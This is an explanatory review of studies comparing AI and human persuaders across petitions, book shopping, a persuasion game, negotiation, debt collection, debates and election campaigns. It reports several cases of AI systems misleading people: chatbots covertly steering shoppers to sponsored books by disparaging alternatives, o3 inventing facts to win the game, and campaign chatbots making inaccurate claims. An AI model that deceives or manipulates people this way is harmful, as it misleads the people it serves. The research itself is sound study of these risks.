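The versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

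These correlations are too imprecise to show that the effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 could reflect a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. With 15 versions and a correlation of 0.05, the range is about −0.5 to 0.5. Each version in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so chance could easily have moved its signing rate by two or three percentage points and hidden a real relationship.

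Better evidence comes from how much people said they had learned. The more participants said they learned from a version of the AI, the more it changed their opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But reported learning didn't predict signing (correlations of −0.15 and −0.16). This fits the explanation that facts drive changes in opinion, and suggests that something else gets people to act.

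The second experiment tested what that might be.

| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely from all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Moved from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Issue information | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

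Issue information was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, although it was among the most effective at changing opinions. The other four strategies fell between commitment escalation and issue information: arousing emotion, appealing to the person's identity, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what an individual action achieves.

Even the least effective strategy worked well and was only 7.5 points behind the best. The strategies varied much more in their effect on opinions, from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants were paid to talk to the AI, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI getting people to act may be getting them to talk to it at all.

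One likely reason opinions and actions differed is that they changed in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Someone who already thinks the government should protect trees has little reason to change their mind, but may never have acted on that view. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters.

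An AI that beats champion debaters by 4.6 points on an opinion scale might not collect more signatures than they would. Its main advantage seems to be the number of facts it can deliver, and extra facts about an issue may do little to get people to act. A human who gives fewer facts but is good at getting a commitment might do better.

An AI that barely changes anyone's opinion could still affect a campaign by getting its existing supporters to sign, give or vote.

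Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations directly in Study 4, so Claude's lead there doesn't depend on assuming that opinions predict behavior. Different instructions might have raised more, because Claude's impact-efficacy strategy wasn't among the three most effective in the petition experiment. But because Study 4 had no AI that wrote at human speed, it is unclear whether Claude would have kept its lead over the canvassers without its advantage in speed and length.

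### A chatbot with books to sell

Shopping is a third kind of action researchers have tested. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a Kindle book from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book after the experiment.

The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were no better than the others on average, so uninfluenced people would choose one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others chatted with one of five AI models, which recommended five books at a time, including one sponsored book.

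| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

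The accuracy figure is the share of books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Chatting by itself made little difference, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. The large increase came when the chatbot had instructions to sell. The five models were about equally good at selling.

The researchers describe the result as nearly triple the search page's rate. But 22.4% is close to what chance would produce, so the search page hardly influenced anyone. It gave the sponsored books a better position but no sales pitch. The 38.8-point gap therefore shows how much more a sales pitch in conversation can achieve than a place at the top of a list.

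The study doesn't show that AI sells better than people, because no human tried to sell the books. A bookshop assistant earning commission on certain titles might also have steered most customers toward them. To compare the two, researchers would have to give a human seller the same catalog, customers and secret instructions.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by presenting the alternatives less favorably. In the condition with the highest sales, they wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often described the unsponsored books flatly or added warnings about them. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the treatment was more unequal. But the models chose their own tactics, so customers who were easy to steer could have prompted more of this unequal treatment.

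Warning people and labeling the sponsored books seemed to help only slightly. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of about 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks later on a new group of participants.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In each condition, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the chatbots created genuine interest in the books, because participants who had been steered were as willing as the others to keep their choice.

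Another explanation is that most people didn't care much which book they got. The average price in the catalog was $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar. Steering people between options they hardly value is probably much easier than selling them something they must pay for. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot had promoted sponsored books. That means roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

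## A game in which the persuader must find out what the other side wants

Few persuasion experiments test how well a persuader finds out what people need, because a persuader with enough facts and arguments can shift people's views without learning much about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that is very hard to win without finding out what the target knows and wants. OpenAI's o3 did far worse than humans in one version of the game and far better in another.

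Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behavior in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket seems to understand that she has a false belief. Language models can often pass written versions of this test, but passing requires only a prediction, and a simple rule such as "people look where they last saw things" gives the right answer. Moore and colleagues wanted to test planning theory of mind, which means using an understanding of someone's mind to change what they do.

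### Two facts that win the game and two that spoil it

The persuader and the target chat by text about three proposals. In one scenario the proposals are AI policies, and each can raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and must get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own likes and dislikes.

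The target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the target learned all nine effects, it would switch to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers proposal C. Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust. It adds a point for each of these that a proposal raises and subtracts a point for each that the proposal lowers. Based on what it already knows, the target gives C 1 point and the other proposals 0.

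| What the persuader has revealed so far | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C also makes the models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A only produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. The persuader must also reveal C's drawback without mentioning B's advantages.

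Which facts will persuade the target depends on the target's preferences. If this target disliked fast development, the first fact would count against A. In half the games, the persuader could see the target's preferences and knowledge on screen, so one well-chosen message could be enough. In the other half, the persuader had to ask for this hidden information.

Although there are three proposals, a persuader who reveals facts at random wins much less than a third of the time. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the result and five don't matter. After *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

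(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both needed facts have come up, given that the harmful ones have not. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

### A bot that only facts can move

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal for its assigned preferences, given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The 124 human persuaders, recruited on Prolific, played about 200 games in each condition, as did o3.

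| | Games won | Questions per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, preferences hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, preferences hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Humans, preferences shown | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, preferences shown | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the other side's preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It made about five disclosures per game, and a player who chose five at random would win about 7% of the time. The humans asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as much.

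The timing of the questions may also have mattered. In one published game, o3 spent its first three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It asked about the bot's preferences only after that, and learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then claimed, with no basis in the game's rules, that the proposal's effect on safety was several times larger than the other effects, but the bot ignored this.

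The result reversed when the persuaders could see the bot's preferences. With that information, o3 was very good at working out which facts would change the bot's choice. The humans did no better with it than without it, so many may have struggled with the calculation. Some people never won in up to five attempts and a few won every time, so 29% is a poor guide to what a skilled person could do.

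The human results come from an earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which compared the same people with o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. That model showed the same reversal, trailing the humans by 11 points when preferences were hidden but winning 78% of games when they were shown.

### What the bot can't show

Moore and colleagues take the result as a sign that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves, while humans can build a model of what causes another person's choices. But they note that the scores can't establish this. o3 may have failed because it planned poorly over several steps or lost track of what it had learned.

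They also acknowledge that the bot is an odd conversation partner. People usually volunteer relevant information and show whether they are following an argument. A persuader that relies on such cues is at a disadvantage with a bot that gives almost none.

Software errors also make the exact success rates less reliable. GPT-4o classified whether each message revealed a fact or asked a question, and the bot then gave a scripted reply. When a person checked 74 messages from across the experiments, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. A persuader in the bot experiment could therefore reveal the right fact and get no credit for it. This affected both human and AI persuaders.

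### Replacing the bot with people

In the second experiment, human targets played the bot's role, with assigned preferences and a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, targets held their own views, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuader could now also try to change what the target cared about. The targets didn't know whether they were talking to a human or to o3.

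| Target | Humans, hidden | o3, hidden | Humans, shown | o3, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 led in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the targets' preferences. When the preferences were hidden, its leads of 17 and 6 points could easily be due to chance.

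These experiments were small, and the researchers excluded much of the data. In the role-playing experiment, they collected 413 games and kept 184. They dropped 47 because the players didn't finish and 182 because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned preferences. This left between 35 and 62 games for each combination of persuader and condition.

The researchers kept 146 of the 422 games in the third experiment. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. After they corrected for testing several hypotheses, o3's lead there narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051).

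In the third experiment, the researchers also excluded about three-quarters of o3's completed games but only about half of the humans'. The persuaders can't have caused this difference, because the exclusion rule depended on a choice the target made before the chat. But the remaining targets may have differed between the two groups. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3's lead became clearly significant in both conditions, so the exclusions don't seem to have created it.

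In one published conversation, the messages attributed to a human persuader read very much like o3's, with the same polished sales pitch and repeated offers to "lock in" a choice. The conversation may be mislabeled, or the person may have used a chatbot.

### How o3 won without asking

Against people with hidden preferences, o3 hardly asked any questions. It averaged 0.4 per game in the role-playing experiment, down from 4.7 against the bot, but its success rate rose from 6% to 51%.

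This is partly because people volunteered information about their preferences, which the bot had not. For example, a target might ask which option was best for the environment, revealing that they cared about it. Finding out the target's preferences had been o3's main weakness, so it had more to gain from this help than the human persuaders did.

The help can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen if it had received the same facts as the human targets. In the role-playing games with hidden preferences, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Even when o3 could see the preferences, they would have persuaded the bot 17% of the time, compared with o3's actual success rate of 66% with people. Either o3 didn't use what it learned from people to choose the right facts, or it could persuade them without doing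 so.

The targets weren't simply making mistakes. In the role-playing experiment, they almost never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. Some of the difference probably came from ties between proposals, where the bot always kept its earlier choice but a person could accept the persuader's proposal.

o3 also used arguments that the bot would have ignored. In a game about school meals, a target preferred a proposal because it improved animal welfare and gave students more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to eat less healthily and waste food, and the target came around to its proposal. In another game, o3 described an ocean energy project with slow turbines that sheltered fish, and said that 2% of its revenue would restore kelp and coral. The game had told it only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy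 production, ocean health and local income, so it had made up the details.

o3 revealed more facts than the human persuaders, as AI did in the expert experiments, and its messages were more than twice as long. But in the role-playing games, its lead remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

The same model can therefore be much worse or much better than the same kind of human persuader, depending on who the target is and what the persuader knows about them. The bot results are more relevant to someone choosing an AI to negotiate with a wary supplier than to someone using it to chat with cooperative volunteers. Moore and colleagues suggest that humans may also do better with people who examine arguments closely, but they haven't tested this.

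### Later models at the bargaining table

o3 dates from April 2025, and Moore and colleagues didn't test a newer model. Negotiation experiments give some idea of whether later models are better at dealing with hidden preferences, since each side usually knows its own priorities but not the other's.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated by text with business students at the end of a course on negotiation. In one exercise, they negotiated the price of a property. If a seller would accept $500,000 and a buyer would pay up to $600,000, for example, there is a surplus of $100,000 to divide. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus on average, and the students got 39.7%. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead could come from having the easier role.

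The other exercise was negotiating a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. It helps to learn what the other side cares about, because each side can then give way on the terms that matter less to it. The students had just had extra training in this, and GPT-5 had extra software, which o3 didn't have, to track the other side's preferences and plan its moves. The students got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead small enough to be due to chance in 40 negotiations, so GPT-5 did about as well as they did.

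Knowing those priorities doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, warranty and delivery date. Some models received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They understood it correctly but often gave the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. By contrast, o3 gained a great deal from seeing the bot's preferences, perhaps because it only had to choose the right facts, not trade concessions over several rounds.

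GPT-5 has also beaten people at planning what others will believe, in a task without conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the player moves characters and objects between rooms so that a character forms a particular belief. For instance, to make Sally think the marble is still in the basket, the player sends her away before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that required a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 48%. The humans, 40 Prolific workers who passed a short screening test, scored between the two. But the characters had no preferences to discover and always did as they were told, so the task is closer to the version of the game in which preferences are shown.

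AI can also be good at drawing out private information when people have a reason to share it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) asked pairs of people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1, a model no newer than o3, interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal. The revision took effect only if both people accepted it, which they did 87% of the time.

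The timing made it safer to be open. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the urgency while the price is undecided, because the seller could hold out for more. Once there is a deal to fall back on, the buyer can mention the deadline, and both sides may find they want a quick sale. The experiment had no human go-between for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have learned more.

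## Debt-collection calls and judged debates

In the study by Choi and colleagues, a Chinese lender's AI callers collected less than its human callers from borrowers who had missed a payment. Unlike the people in those negotiation experiments, these borrowers had not agreed to take part, and they may not have wanted to pick up the phone.

### Who called whom

The lender introduced AI callers in 2018 to handle a high volume of cases and save on wages. Two of its rules for dividing the work let the researchers compare AI and human callers fairly.

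A company rule created a randomized experiment among borrowers who were late for the second time. Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of their debts with more than 300 yuan (about $42) still to repay. Human callers handled a random half of these debts throughout. AI called about the other half on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and humans took over on day 6.

The other rule left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with AI permanently, while humans took over larger ones by day 6. Someone who owes 299 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 301, so comparing debts just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, shows what happens when humans never take over.

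Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each borrower repaid, giving slightly less weight to later payments. By day 5 of the randomized experiment, human callers had collected about 50 yuan of every 100 overdue, and AI about 38. Most of that gap closed within days of the handover.

| Days after the due date | Who was calling the AI group | Shortfall in repayment (percentage points) |
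|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 |
| 5 | AI | 12 |
| 10 | Humans | 2 |
| 30 | Humans | 0.8 |
| 360 | Humans | 0.7 |

When AI callers handled a debt permanently, the shortfall grew to 9 points after a month and was still around 5 points after a year. It was largest among borrowers with low credit scores, perhaps because those with high scores needed only a reminder, which AI can give.

The comparison at the cutoff is less reliable than the randomized experiment because something besides the callers probably differed there too. On day 2, AI was also calling about 80% of the debts just above 300 yuan, yet there was already a 4-point gap. If the callers were the only difference, humans would have had to collect 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points more than AI that day, over twice the gap in the randomized experiment.

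### Lasting damage from four days of AI

After a year, borrowers who started with AI had repaid about 1% less of the original overdue payment than those who only heard from humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments. About 60% of the human group missed the next payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. By the twelfth payment, the difference had narrowed to 1.3 points.

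Choi and colleagues suggest that AI calls alienated people from the company and that later human calls couldn't repair the damage. To check whether any less effective first call has this effect, they looked at human calls that brought in less money. First calls at weekends brought in 1.5 points less on the first day than weekday calls, and recently hired callers brought in 1.1 points less than experienced ones, but both gaps disappeared within days.

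But these setbacks were much smaller than AI's. About 8% of AI's first-day shortfall remained after a year. 8% of 1.5 points is about 0.1 points, which would be very hard to detect. The researchers acknowledge that a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done similar long-term damage.

Borrowers in the AI group may have missed more payments later because they had learned to expect an easier collector, rather than because they held a grudge from the first four days. Under the company's rules, borrowers who fell behind again generally stayed in the same group, so many in the AI group would have heard from AI first each time.

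### The weight of a promise

Callers try to get borrowers to promise a payment, because people dislike breaking their word. On the first call each borrower answered, about 44% promised the AI to pay, roughly 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human. Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI, but its calls were about 31 seconds shorter after adjusting for the time of day.

Promises to the AI also seem to have been less binding. Borrowers who promised a human caller they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human and made no promise, compared with a difference of 13 points among those who spoke to the AI. Choi and colleagues think borrowers may feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking one.

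Some of this difference comes from how the company recorded promises. When a research assistant read 100 AI calls marked as containing a promise, only 84 contained one. Correcting for such errors would raise the 13 points to about 17, still well below 25. Borrowers also chose whether to make a promise, so the people who promised a human may have differed from those who promised the AI.

Human callers also called each borrower 29% more often on day 2, and their pay depended on what they collected. Choi and colleagues use differences among the human callers to estimate that the longer gaps between AI calls explain about 1.7 points of the AI's 8.8-point shortfall that day. The AI's weaker follow-up after borrowers promised to pay might explain another 1.4 points.

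Human callers could also pressure borrowers by phoning the parents or colleagues listed as their emergency contacts. In April 2022, the company stopped both human and AI callers from phoning these contacts before day 5. Through day 4, AI trailed human callers by 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points afterwards, so the calls to contacts probably helped the humans but don't explain most of their lead.

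The remaining gap could be due as much to the AI's limited skill as to the moral weight of a promise. The software sorted whatever a borrower said into one of seven categories and gave a scripted type of reply. It asked for payment within two hours and could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. A human caller could spend a few minutes working out how the borrower might find the money.

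A researcher could separate the two explanations by using the same caller and varying only whether people know it is a machine. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues that did this with an attractive offer to renew a loan. The AI callers were as successful as proficient human callers when they didn't identify themselves, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. That suggests people respond to knowing the caller is a machine, even when what it says is good enough to persuade them. The result may not apply to debt collection, though, because agreeing to a welcome offer is very different from paying an overdue bill.

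### Have newer systems caught up?

The lender upgraded its AI five times between 2021 and 2022. The largest improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, about a quarter of the shortfall. All of these systems were much simpler than the language models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would perform.

No published field experiment seems to have repeated the comparison on real debts with a modern voice AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* that the newer models were still too soft, tending to concede more than human negotiators. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) compared human and AI collectors in an experiment with 3,514 people in 11 European countries, but they measured reactions such as trust, fairness and stigma, not money collected.

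AI is getting closer to people in sales tests. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a telesales agent built from recordings of calls. Seven experienced evaluators scored recorded calls without knowing which ones came from the AI. It matched human agents at introductions and at explaining the product, but did worse at handling objections and pushing for a sale. The developers then used the evaluators' comments to improve it, which closed much of the gap. The evaluators' scores don't measure sales, though, and an agent tuned to their comments might please them more than it pleases customers.

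A larger test measured actual purchases and found almost no difference between AI and human sellers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent called Javo with human staff on 20 websites that offered live chat. Among visitors who engaged with the chat, 11.26% bought something when the agent was an AI and 11.20% when it was a human. Each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with human staff.

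Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. Counting only engaged visitors could also distort the comparison if the AI and the human staff drew different people into chats. And a shopper who opens a chat on a travel site may already want to buy, unlike someone avoiding a debt collector. So the tie doesn't reverse the debt result, but it does show that humans don't always have a large lead in getting people to pay.

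The tie may also depend on specialized training. Javo's developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and in a separate comparison on 100 websites, its conversion rate was 21.6% higher than a leading general-purpose model's. If that ratio held on the 20 sites with human staff, the general-purpose model would have sold to about 9.3% of engaged visitors, fewer than the humans did.

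Modern voice systems can hold people's attention through longer and more demanding calls than the AI debt callers' calls, which lasted only 28 seconds on average. In a field experiment on hiring, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by a voice AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. The AI's interviews were more consistent and seem to have gathered more useful information. Applicants want the call to go well, so this isn't a test of persuasion.

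### Winning over the judges

Speakers in a competitive debate try to convince an audience while an opponent argues back. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 text debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters then read an anonymized version of each six-turn debate, picked a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

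The model won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts (51.2%). If the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%, but the real uncertainty is greater because five raters judged each debate. The result is therefore a tie with experienced debaters, and the experiment can't show which side was slightly better.

The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, even though it won only about half the time. One reason may be that raters scored presentation as well as substance, and a debater can gain points for a clear, formal style without winning more debates. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most matters of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. The human rankings are also rough, since each person took part in only about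 five debates.

Choosing the winner of a debate is different from changing one's mind. A rater who wants zoos to close can decide that the defender of zoos argued better and still want them to close, or decide that the defender lost but become less hostile to zoos after remembering one fact about endangered species. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views tended to shift toward the side they picked as the winner, whether that side was the AI or a human. This doesn't show that winning caused the shift, because raters who had come to agree with one side may have been more likely to call it the winner.

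The 51.2% figure also doesn't show how persuasive either side was, since two excellent debaters could tie and so could two poor ones.

An opponent may also weaken one of AI's main advantages in private chats. When AI beat champion debaters in conversations with individual targets, it made far more claims than they did, and the targets were bad at noticing the false ones. In a public debate, an expert opponent can point out false claims and tell the audience which of 30 claims matter. Nobody has tested whether this explains the closer result, which could also be due to the model being weaker than most of those used in the private chats.

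An earlier system, IBM's Project Debater, lost a live debate in 2019 to the champion debater Harish Natarajan, despite having more information. It argued for preschool subsidies, and audience support for its side fell from 79% to 62%, even though more people said the system had enriched their knowledge than said Natarajan had. Natarajan had more room to gain, since only 13% of the audience had started on his side.

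### Speaking instead of typing

Project Debater and the debt callers both spoke aloud, while nearly all the experiments that AI has won used text. People may be most persuasive when others can hear or see them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport, embodied empathy and the persuader's standing may matter more in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, though they also mention research that casts doubt on this.

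One of those studies, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), found that people considered video more believable than text, but that it had only a slightly larger effect on their attitudes and on what they intended to do. The study tested one-way messages, so it provides little evidence about live conversation, where a speaker can respond to a frown or a pause.

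In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested live conversations. Trained professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practiced attentive, nonjudgmental listening.

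The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more deeply, but it didn't make the story any more persuasive. This weakens the idea that human warmth would let people overtake AI on a video call, but doesn't rule it out, because people could see a human canvasser whether or not the canvasser listened well. Measuring what presence adds would require the same canvassers to make the same case by text.

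*The Sound of Persuasion* had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI voices that tried to change their view on a political topic. All the AI callers had the same instructions, but some had a male-sounding voice and others a female-sounding one. Overall, the two were equally persuasive. The female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women, while the male-sounding voices showed no such drop. A voice can therefore affect how people receive an argument in ways that plain text doesn't. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether AI is still more persuasive than people by phone.

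There is good reason to expect a smaller AI lead in spoken conversation, whatever the effect of warmth or presence, because typing slowed the human persuaders down much more than speaking would have. The elite debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. At that speaking pace, the AI's average message in the text chats would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a stranger on the phone for that long without interrupting.

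Speaking aloud would therefore slow AI down much as the human-speed constraint did, and that constraint removed its lead over the coached debaters. A spoken AI could still fit more facts into each sentence than most people can recall on the spot. But the gap in persuasiveness between AI and professionals who already make their case aloud, such as charity fundraisers, could be much smaller than it was in text.

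## Voters in real campaigns

Most of the people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation before it began, but a political campaign first has to get the attention of the voters on its contact list. Researchers know much more about what happens after a voter starts talking to an AI than about how many voters will start.

### Arguing for candidates in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and rated their preference again. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

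*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, gave a lower figure of "a couple of percentage points" for the US experiment as a whole. The pro-Trump AI therefore probably moved Harris voters less.

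The effects were larger in tests with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where the AI moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. The largest shift came from a separate test with 500 people in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

One likely reason for the difference is that voters' views were more settled in the presidential race. By late 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about the legal status of psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. But the elections differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

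The journal's referees reviewed an early version of the paper that covered only the US experiments. One asked how many people had changed sides, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 is conceding very little. Another noted that the researchers hadn't measured political behavior, such as turnout or donations. In that version, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is better than a canvasser at winning votes. The available comparison is with advertising. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a short conversation with the AI was about four times as persuasive as a television ad. But the figure for ads came from earlier experiments with different participants, and Chen, Kalla and Le warn that such a comparison may not hold.

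The chatbots also made inaccurate claims, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries. A campaign that used one would be responsible for what the chatbot told voters. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, told NPR that he thinks this risk outweighs the benefits, especially if the chatbot writes in the candidate's voice.

### Seven models against campaign ads

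In their experiments with 19,145 Americans, Chen, Kalla and Le also directly compared chatbots with ads. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to chat with one of four AI models, watch a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video, or see something unrelated to politics. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition charged to state residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

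The table shows how much each one raised the share of people who supported its side, in percentage points over the control group.

| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Ad | 13.5 | 5.9 |

On immigration, the chatbots beat the ad by 6.8 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the ad's 9.7-point effect from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Every chatbot had a larger effect than even the unadjusted figure.

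These effects look much larger than those in the study of presidential candidates, but they measure how many people came to support a position, whereas that study measured how far the average person moved on a scale.

Differences between the models were smaller than the gap between chatbots and ads. Claude came first on both issues. It led Grok by 3.6 and 3.2 points, and the two leads taken together are unlikely to be due to chance. The order below Claude is less certain because it depended on the instructions. GPT-4.1 was second when simply told to persuade (17.1 points, averaged over the two issues) and last when told to use information (12.7).

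In November 2025, the researchers tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, alongside Grok 4. They left out the ad, reasoning that the older models had already beaten it. The comparison with ads therefore covers only four of the seven models and relies on the borrowed figure for one of the two issues.

Chen, Kalla and Le call the ad "human persuasion", but a recorded video, unlike a person, can't answer an objection or ask what the viewer cares about. The ad also got less of the participant's time than the chatbot did. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read, and participants also spent time typing replies. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, tested canvassers and debaters who could respond to each target and had as many turns as the AI. Beating an ad matters to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it isn't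 evidence that AI is more persuasive than a canvasser.

An earlier paper with some of the same researchers suggests how much the choice of video matters. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people. The first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher describing hard-working students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had been unusually persuasive before. Claude moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video moved them by 0.35, and the two were still tied five weeks later.

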